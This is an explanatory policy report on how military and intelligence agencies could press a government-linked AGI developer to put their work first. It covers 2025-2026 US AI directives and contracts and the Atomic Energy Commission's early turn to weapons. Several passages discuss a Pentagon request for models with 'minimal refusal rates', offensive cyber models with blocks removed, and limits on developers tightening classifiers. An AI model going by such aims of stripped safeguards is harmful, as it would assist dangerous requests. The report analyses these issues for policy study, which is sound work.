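# Pressure to redirect a government-linked AGI developer toward military and intelligence work

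## What is a government-linked AGI developer, and what would redirecting it mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An organization trying to build AGI is government-linked if the state owns it, charters it, regulates it as a utility, holds shares in it or is its main customer. Supporters of such a link hope it would put safety and public benefit ahead of profit, or protect the technology from theft. But it would also give military and intelligence agencies a way to press the developer to do their work first. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the atomic bomb program after the Second World War and put weapons first in its early years. No AGI developer in the United States is known to have a comparable status, so much of what follows is inference from older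 institutions and from the government's dealings with private companies.

### AGI, charter and compute

Definitions of AGI differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how to make a US government project safer, requires human-level ability "in all cognitive areas", which would exclude a system with a few persistent weaknesses. The exact threshold probably matters less here than in other contexts, since an army or a spy agency can use a system that falls well short of it. Congress has already required the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) to consider AGI. Section 1535 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026 established an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the secretary of defense, with a report to Congress due by January 31, 2027, according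 to the summary in the AI law database AGORA (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee's task as studying the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

A charter is the statute or founding document that sets a developer's purposes, powers and overseers. A private company's directors and shareholders can usually amend its founding documents, but only Congress can amend a federal statute.

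Compute is the computing capacity a developer needs to train, test and run its models. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal, divides the AI supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. The first two layers supply the compute, and only a few companies in the world can pay for it at scale. While a chip is running one customer's job, nobody else can use it.

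### Five forms of government link

The forms differ in who appoints the developer's leaders, who pays them and who can overrule them. The table shows the usual arrangement for each form, but a particular statute or contract could differ.

| Form | Who appoints the leaders | Who pays | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The president or a department head | Congress, through the budget | The president, within the law; Congress |
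| Federal charter | Whoever the charter names, often the president with the Senate's consent | Congress, the developer's customers, or both | Congress, by amending the charter; any overseer with a veto under it |
| Utility regulation | Shareholders, through a board | Customers and investors | The regulator, on matters within its legal powers |
| Government shareholding | Shareholders, among them the government | Customers and investors, among them the government | A majority of votes, or the government alone if it holds a veto |
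| Dependence on government contracts | Shareholders, through a board | Mainly government agencies | Nobody formally, but the main customer can leave |

The US government does not own an AGI developer, but it does own computers. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported in November that the Department of Energy planned nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories in partnership with technology companies. One of them, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to go further and run its own cloud services and models alongside private ones. Hastings-Woodhouse examines the extreme case, but does not argue for or against it. In that case, the government would bring all AGI development into one project under its direct control. An ordinary government project would ultimately answer to the president, who also commands the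 armed forces, its most demanding customer. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model.

No AGI developer has a federal charter either. Charters and state ownership overlap, because the government can own a chartered body outright. A charter adds purposes fixed in law, which an official cannot change by giving an order. It can also make the body less dependent on the government's annual budget. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, is a federal corporation that sells electricity and gets most of its funding from its customers.

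It is less clear whether the United States regulates AI developers as utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal use "utility regulation" to mean rules on market structure that keep private firms competing and stop them from abusing their power. No federal statute treats AI developers that way. President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The order expressly does not create a power to require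 licenses.

Events in the same month looked less voluntary. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable them worldwide until the start of July. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this amounts to de facto licensing and is "voluntary" in name only. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know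 about it, including which models it covers.

The United States has strong informal control over releases and could fall back on export law, but it has no utility regulation in the proper sense. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan congressional discussion draft with requirements for frontier models, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records a House bill for federal oversight that went to committee on July 23.

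The federal government is not known to own part of any leading AI developer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI were "very preliminary" and that a deal would likely need an act of Congress. A foreign state is closer to being a shareholder than the federal government is. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, co-led an Anthropic funding round in February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

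The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. The U.S. government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, a holding that other shareholders can easily outvote. But its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Either kind of stake in an AI company would create a conflict of interest. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to hold back one of the company's models.

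That leaves contracts, which do exist. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a directive on AI in national security. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies are to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients that agencies are also to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. A company that depends on government work would find that clause hard to ignore, but none of the leading AGI developers is known to earn most of its income from the government, so such dependence is only a possibility. Using several vendors spreads the work among companies, but it also makes each of them easier to replace.

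### The security customers

Three groups of American agencies could be security customers, meaning they buy from, direct or fund a developer for military, intelligence or nuclear-weapons purposes. The military services are the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The Coast Guard is a partial case because it normally sits in the Department of Homeland Security. The intelligence agencies include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSA. The nuclear-weapons agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Department of Energy and maintains the country's warheads. Trump addressed NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2026), to the heads of the departments of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA, among others.

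Some of these bodies have more than one role. The NSA is a potential user of frontier models and also decides which models fall under the pre-release scheme. The Department of Energy funds both civilian science and nuclear weapons, and its planned supercomputers are going to Argonne and Oak Ridge, which do mostly open research, and to Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes a further role. Under NSPM-11, the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA are to help companies secure their data centers, which could include joint testing and research. Measuring how much of a developer's effort goes to security customers would therefore require sorting the work by its purpose, not just by which agency pays for it.

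### Measuring redirection

Redirection is a change in a developer's priorities that is made to serve security customers and that harms its other chartered purposes. A new military contract does not qualify if it takes nothing away from the developer's other work. Neither does a cut to civilian research that managers make because the money has run out. Outsiders cannot observe managers' motives directly, but with access to the records they could track four things.

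The most obvious measure of redirection is how the developer divides its money, staff and compute. Budgets and job titles give a rough picture, though secret programs leave gaps. Compute is also hard to assign because a developer may train one large model and then adapt it for hospitals and for the Air Force, and there is no natural way to divide the compute used in the original training between them. Compute used for only one customer's work is easier to assign.

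The research agenda can change even if the budget doesn't, because the same team can drop one problem and take up another. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research because nobody yet knows which will succeed. In a project organized that way, an observer could see when a line of research ended. Hastings-Woodhouse also calls for a plan to use automated researchers on safety as well as capability. The balance between the two would be worth watching if AI systems did much of the work.

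The public can most easily see changes in what a developer publishes and releases: which papers appear, which models the public can use, and how long after the government it gets them. The June 2026 episodes would count as such changes, but they do not by themselves amount to redirection. The Congressional Research Service describes the Anthropic model at issue as having advanced cyber capabilities, and a government may hold back a dangerous product without wanting the developer to work on anything else. Calling the delay redirection would require evidence that it served the agencies' own projects.

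The last measure is the set of limits on what customers may do with a model, together with the safety tests it must pass before release. These can change without any change in spending. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints at which a team must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for the next stage. If managers waived a checkpoint to meet a military deadline, the waiver would not appear in the accounts. Limits on use can also change without any action by the developer. NSPM-11 requires the secretary of war to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, and if a developer follows government policy on autonomous weapons, its limits would change with that directive.

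### Share and amount

A fall in the civilian share of a developer's work is easy to mistake for a fall in civilian work. Suppose that a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 80 to civilian work and 20 to security customers. Two things might happen next:

- The total stays at 100 and the split becomes 50–50: civilian work falls from 80 units to 50.
- The total grows to 300 and the split becomes 50–50: civilian work rises from 80 units to 150.

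The civilian share drops from 80% to 50% in both cases, but in the second the civilian researchers have almost twice as much as before. Whether they lost anything depends on what would have happened without the security customers. If military money paid for the growth, the civilian researchers gained. If the developer would have reached 300 units anyway and kept its old split, they would have had 240 units, so the security customers left them with 90 fewer.

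The need for safety work tends to grow with the systems, which complicates the matter. Companies' own rules reflect this. As of 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI repeated its evaluations each time "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. A safety team that kept the same staff and machines while the models grew several times larger could therefore fall behind without any cut in absolute terms. The share of resources that goes to safety may thus be a better measure than the amount, although for civilian science and public services the amount is usually what matters.

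### When redirection is legitimate

Redirection is not wrong by definition. Defense is a legitimate public purpose, and a charter may name it, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did. Sitaraman and Pascal base their whole case for public AI on national security, which they take to include protection against cyberattacks and pandemics. Hastings-Woodhouse worries a good deal about a reckless project but still thinks stopping autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world should be a key American priority. A developer that refused all such work might be failing the public that paid for it.

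How worrying a change is depends on whether it follows the charter's process and on what it displaces. Suppose a chartered developer's board votes, within its powers and on the record, to give half of its new compute to cyber defense for two years, while safety testing goes on as before. Civilian users might object, but they would know whom to hold responsible. If instead an official telephones the chief executive and a team skips one safety test to have a model ready for a demonstration, the case is more worrying, even though far less compute has changed hands. Lutnick's reported warning to Altman was somewhat informal in this way, since it came within weeks of an order that disclaimed any power to require approval. OpenAI is a private company, so he had no statutory procedure to bypass, but a chartered developer would have one, and outsiders could check the request against it.

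The check would depend on how clearly the charter set the developer's priorities. If Congress listed defense, science and public benefit as purposes without ranking them, managers could justify almost any division of the work as serving one of the three, and critics would struggle to show that redirection had occurred.

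## What do military and intelligence agencies want from an AI developer?

Military and intelligence agencies would probably ask a chartered developer for much the same things they already ask of private ones. They want the newest commercial models on their classified networks, soon after release and with few limits on use. The money they offer is small for a company with OpenAI's sales, but a developer without commercial customers might come to depend on it.

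### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The military's wants are clearest in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. In it Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Three concern fighting. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways to fight with AI and against it. Agent Network applies AI agents to battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Ender's Foundry is for faster simulations.
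- Two concern intelligence. The goal of Open Arsenal is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant has to do with deterrence, but Hegseth's description is too vague to tell what the software would do.
- Two concern everyday work. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, and Enterprise Agents is a plan for automating office workflows.

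Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months. The services, combatant commands and defense agencies each had to pick at least three projects to follow these.

For a developer, the deadlines matter more than the projects. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. A developer that took two months to check how a new model behaves with classified data would be at a disadvantage. He also gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not add their own limits.

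Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. He did not define the word and may have meant agreement between offices, but he put speed first in either case. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

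The exception for statutes limits what the board can waive. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses Hegseth's demand for speed alongside the binding rules that Congress wrote into the defense policy act for fiscal 2026. The committee versions of that act included frameworks for governing AI and teams to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The board cannot waive any of these provisions that became law. It likewise could not waive a safety test in a developer's statutory charter, but it could waive one that existed only in Pentagon policy.

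### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies in NSPM-11, where he called for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". He gave the agencies 120 days, until October 3, to change their buying procedures so that they could get new models quickly. Officials had 90 days to write a computing plan that should include high-security AI facilities and a test range.

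The memorandum's most demanding clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that after delivery no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency needs a waiver to keep a company whose conduct has repeatedly clashed with the memorandum's policies. Waivers last a year at most, and the agency's head must report each one to the White House in writing.

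Observers have described the memorandum quite differently. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasized speed, along with protection against foreign theft. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and the June executive order as the start of a "more cautious, custodial stance". "Custodial" seems more accurate than "cautious". Trump wants stronger protection against theft of the models and tighter control over who can alter them or switch them off, but little in the memorandum would slow the agencies' own use of them.

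### What each use asks of a developer

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting".

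The table matches six uses with the public documents. The last column is partly inference.

| Use | Where it appears | What it would ask of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | 2025 contracts | Models on classified networks, cleared staff, tuning on secret data |
| Planning and battle management | Agent Network, Ender's Foundry | Agents that work with military software and seldom refuse questions about targets |
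| Logistics and office work | 2025 contracts, GenAI.mil, Enterprise Agents | Little beyond the commercial product and secure hosting |
| Cyber operations | Defense in NSPM-11; offense not spelled out | Models that can find and exploit software flaws, with the usual blocks removed |
| Autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive on autonomy, perhaps Swarm Forge | Small models that run on the weapon itself, and long testing |
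| Weapons research | Open Arsenal, Energy Department work under NSPM-11 | Large blocks of compute and scientists with access to weapons data |

Neither memorandum explicitly mentions offensive cyber operations in its public text. The closest reference is an abbreviation in Hegseth's, C-C5ISRT, for efforts against an enemy's command, cyber and surveillance systems. But Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his, so the omission is weak evidence that the government doesn't want AI for such operations.

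Most of these uses need classified networks. A source told Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that people on unclassified networks mostly want help with PowerPoint slides. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research center at Georgetown, described more serious uses in the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). She said that much of modern warfare consists of people in command centers making hard decisions about fast-moving events, and that AI can help them by summarizing information or looking through surveillance feeds.

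On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for more sensitive material (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists three well-known model developers (Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI), the chipmaker Nvidia, three cloud providers (Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and the startup Reflection. In a letter of July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth why he had picked Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model (Warren, 2026).

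Work on classified networks requires cleared staff as well as software. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) commits the company to send engineers with security clearances and to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI is large enough to spare them, but at a small chartered developer, a few safety researchers on classified work could be a large part of the team. They also could not discuss what they found with colleagues who lacked a clearance. OpenAI's agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

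The Pentagon has also sought a model that rarely refuses requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document. OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement within hours. The Pentagon evidently made the request, whether or not it appears in the signed contract. There is an ordinary reason to make it, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal unit. But a model with a low refusal rate across the board would also be more likely to comply with requests it should refuse.

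Agencies also want a guaranteed supply of AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of its dispute with the model's maker, Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate that the move to other suppliers was about 90% complete. Having several suppliers protects a customer if one falls behind or withdraws. A government that had put its best researchers and compute into one chartered developer would have less of that protection, and might demand more control over the developer to compensate.

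The 2025 contracts make the companies advisers to their customer. All four include a clause on two-way information sharing. According to an excerpt in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the developers must also give the Pentagon "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubts that AI companies are especially good at such forecasts. Her doubt seems reasonable, because a company that sells models has a stake in which risks its customer worries about.

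The agencies do not yet have what they want. In January, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* named Grok, xAI's model, as part of GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok was not added until August 31, along with ChatGPT. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a paid model at home took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to email. A better model would not fix these limits, so the developer's engineers would have to spend time on the customer's systems that they would otherwise spend on a civilian program.

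### Who steers policy

On October 4, 2026, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force": Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Michael, from the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority or budget. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the treasury among the other members. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

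Two of the four leaders therefore come from security customers. Michael's position is the more awkward, because he oversees the Pentagon's move to new AI suppliers and will also advise the president on how to govern them. He cannot set policy alone, however. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps in which Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favor some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. The Commerce Department, which is not a security customer, manages the existing voluntary reviews of new models. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing regulation among several agencies.

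The force cannot give a developer orders, but its members can use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson, for instance, has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. For a chartered developer, such a group would be an informal channel to the president that bypassed the developer's board. Congress could not easily close that channel by law, because presidents can take advice from whomever they like.

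The term "superintelligence" has already spread to the Pentagon, which renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office on November 18, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### The size of the demand

Each of the July 2025 contracts has a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on OpenAI in one year, that would equal 0.4% of that revenue. Spread evenly over the contract's two years, the money would equal 0.2% a year.

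Those figures are more than a year old, and the newer agreements are probably worth more. The prices of the May 2026 deals are not public. Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the deals permit all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. If the Pentagon bought a subscription for each of its three million personnel at an assumed $25 a month, it would pay roughly $900 million a year, or 1.8% of OpenAI's revenue. Agents that run all day on classified data could cost far more.

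Military and intelligence agencies could certainly pay more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, including $47.2 billion for munitions, which is almost as much as OpenAI's yearly revenue. One percent of the total would be about $10.7 billion, based on the exact figure in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The total excludes nuclear weapons programs, which Congress funds in another bill.

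A chartered developer might have no large commercial sales, so it could come to depend on military and intelligence contracts. Suppose Congress gave it $1 billion a year for safety research and public services. One contract that paid $200 million in a year would then supply a sixth of its income, whereas a contract of that size is a very small part of OpenAI's. Four such contracts would supply 44% of the chartered developer's income, and losing them would force it to dismiss staff and give up compute. The danger depends on how much the developer would lose by refusing the work, so it would be smaller for one with, say, $20 billion of secure public funding, since the same four contracts would supply under 4% of its income.

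Security customers can also offer more than money. They control access to secret data and clearances, and under NSPM-11 they may soon have more high-security computing centers. A developer that relied on those centers would depend on the agencies even if it took no money from them.

### Where the demand fits a safety mission

These agencies want some things that a safety-minded developer would want anyway. The best example is protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and train away its safeguards. Under NSPM-11, security agencies are to give willing companies help that may include intelligence about threats, staff vetting, and joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its flaws. The agencies are also to help against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another. A small public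 developer could hardly defend itself against a foreign intelligence service without such help.

A developer whose models find software flaws could similarly aid cyber defense by helping to get those flaws fixed before attackers use them. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the executive order of June 2 includes plans for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity.

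Trump told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to write standard methods for testing it. By controllability he means being able to monitor and correct a system, which is close to what many safety researchers work on. By steerability he means being able to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, but a perfectly steerable system would follow a reckless order as readily as a sensible one. Developers guard against that partly with refusals and classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), which are the features a customer in a hurry is most likely to see as defects.

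OpenAI says that its agreement lets it keep full discretion over its safeguards, and that it runs and updates the classifiers itself. Three months later, Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company can materially change a system without the government's approval. The order, NSPM-11, does not define a material change. If a stricter classifier counts as one, OpenAI could need the Pentagon's permission to tighten its own safeguards.

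Outsiders have little way to judge how the agencies test what they buy. After the 2025 awards, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, criticized an official for speaking only of "risk management practices" when asked about the companies, instead of promising to work with them on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, as DefenseScoop reported. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* says that even basic information is missing about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are. Warren ends her letter by asking what tests the department runs to compare different companies' models for the same task. A full answer would help show how much testing the department can do within Hegseth's 30 days.

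## Why did the Atomic Energy Commission put weapons first?

The Atomic Energy Commission put weapons first mainly because the government wanted many more bombs as the Cold War began, and because hardly anyone else was ready to use what the Commission's plants made. Its charter ranked defense above every other purpose, which made the choice lawful and hard to contest. But the Commission would probably have done much the same without that ranking.

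*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the Commission's official history, is the fullest account of the early years. It describes an "inexorable shift" between 1947 and 1952 from hopes for a peaceful atom to the building of an arsenal. Hewlett and Duncan had complete access to the Commission's files, and they write that the Commission never made them change an interpretation. The compiler of an online bibliography is warier, calling their work a "first draft" and noting that, by Hewlett's own account, Commission officials could modify it. The most serious gap is that Hewlett and Duncan saw how many weapons the military asked for but could not print the figures, so readers can follow the arguments over expansion but cannot judge whether the requests were reasonable.

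### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the bomb program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members were appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. They served full time, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country (mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who produced the material without permission could go to prison.

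Congress wanted atomic energy to improve public welfare, raise the standard of living, strengthen free competition and promote world peace. But the Commission was to pursue these aims only "so far as practicable" and "subject at all times to the paramount objective" of protecting the country's "common defense and security". Defense therefore took priority when the aims conflicted, but Congress did not specify how much work each purpose should get, and it reserved no fixed share of money, staff or material for civilian use. It did direct the Commission to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", although the Commission could provide for its own needs first. Civilians had a firmer claim on radioactive by-products, because Congress told the Commission to give preference to applicants who wanted them for research or medical treatment.

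The president, not the commissioners, decided at least once a year how much fissionable material to produce. The Commission could make weapons only with his express consent, which he had to renew every year, and he could order it to deliver material or finished weapons to the armed forces. The yearly consent was a civilian check on the making of bombs, but it also left the largest decision about the Commission's priorities to the president, who was also commander in chief.

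Congress set up three committees around the Commission:

| Committee | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Military Liaison Committee | Representatives of the War and Navy departments | Consultation on anything it considered military; a route of appeal to the president |
| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians appointed by the president | Advice on scientific and technical matters |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Full and current information; control of all atomic energy bills |

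The military had stronger powers than the scientists. If the liaison committee objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, such as giving weapons research too little plutonium, it could go to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The scientific advisers had no such right and could only try to persuade the commissioners. The director of the Commission's Division of Military Application also had to be a member of the armed forces.

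### A nearly empty arsenal

The Commission took over the atomic energy program from the Army on January 1, 1947. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), Lilienthal and his colleagues soon found that weapons needed most of their resources, and their original goal of developing peaceful uses of atomic energy became a lower priority.

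On April 3, 1947, the commissioners gave President Truman a short report to read in his office. The number of atomic bombs was so secret that the typists had left a blank, and Lilienthal supplied the figure aloud. Truman then read that "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that had assembled the bombs had broken up, and the Army had not finished training its own. The reactors that made the plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State, were in a precarious condition. Buck lists nuclear components for two bombs in fiscal 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948.

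A second document had more effect on civilian work. On April 2, Lilienthal and the military leaders signed a memorandum stating that the supply of weapons was inadequate. They recommended limiting other uses of fissionable material to essential research that might improve the production of materials and weapons, and set a maximum for those uses in kilograms. Truman endorsed the memorandum on April 16. So within four months of taking over, and more than two years before the Soviet Union tested a bomb, the Commission had asked the president to give weapons priority for fissionable material, its scarcest resource.

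The commissioners were also politically weak, because the Senate was still debating whether to confirm them while they prepared these papers. Some senators accused Lilienthal of communist sympathies, and others said he was excluding the military. Homer Capehart, a Republican from Indiana, suggested giving atomic energy back to the Army. On April 3 the Senate voted 52–38 against sending the nominations back to committee, which in effect saved them. The commissioners must have known that they might lose the program if they seemed slow to build bombs, though Hewlett and Duncan do not say that the fight pushed them toward weapons.

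The Commission spent the next two years repairing and enlarging what it had inherited. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) describes how it solved the problems at Hanford, decided to build two more reactors there, and moved ordnance work out of Los Alamos so the laboratory could concentrate on weapons research. Tests in the Pacific in 1948 produced better designs, which let the Commission double the stockpile. In May 1949, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that they needed far more bombs than the plants could make. To make them, the Commission would have to redesign one of the new reactors and build a fourth plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium.

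### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. On October 5, according to Time's *A Matter of Energy*, the commissioner Lewis Strauss sent Lilienthal a memo recommending an all-out effort on a "superbomb", or hydrogen bomb, which would get most of its power from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Several prominent physicists agreed with Strauss, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, as did the leaders of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, who had fought for more than a year to create a civilian commission, had his staff study the hydrogen bomb that fall.

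Lilienthal's commission asked its scientific advisers whether it was doing enough for "the common defense and security", a phrase from the 1946 Act. The Act also mentions world peace and public welfare, but the Commission did not ask about them. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on October 29 and 30 to consider the question. The advisers also heard from the chairmen of the Joint Chiefs and the Military Liaison Committee.

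The advisers still recommended against an all-out program. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote in an addendum quoted by the Nuclear Museum that the weapon's practical effect would be "almost one of genocide". But the advisers supported giving high priority to smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield and were not asking for a return to civilian work, so the dispute was largely over which weapons to build.

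The five commissioners disagreed, with Strauss and Gordon Dean in favor of the bomb. They sent their views straight to Truman. In his covering letter to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), Lilienthal noted that they had not given copies to the secretaries of state or defense. Their independence did not help them much. Truman took advice from a special committee of the National Security Council, and the Joint Chiefs wrote their own report, which the scientific advisers could not get permission to see, as Hewlett and Duncan record.

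On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He called this part of his responsibility as commander in chief. Lilienthal left on February 15, though apparently not in protest at Truman's decision. He seems to have decided to resign before Truman made it, since Hewlett and Duncan place his choice earlier in their account of that winter.

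The order immediately created a shortage of reactor capacity. A hydrogen bomb was expected to need large amounts of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Commission could make tritium only in the reactors that were producing plutonium for ordinary bombs, so making more tritium meant making less plutonium. In May 1950 the Commission avoided choosing between them by deciding to build two more reactors.

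### Korea and the expansion

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. On August 8, Truman ordered a study of how to produce more fissionable material, and on October 9 he approved the resulting plan. Anders and colleagues put its cost at $1.4 billion, as much as the Army had spent on all the plants it built for the wartime bomb project.

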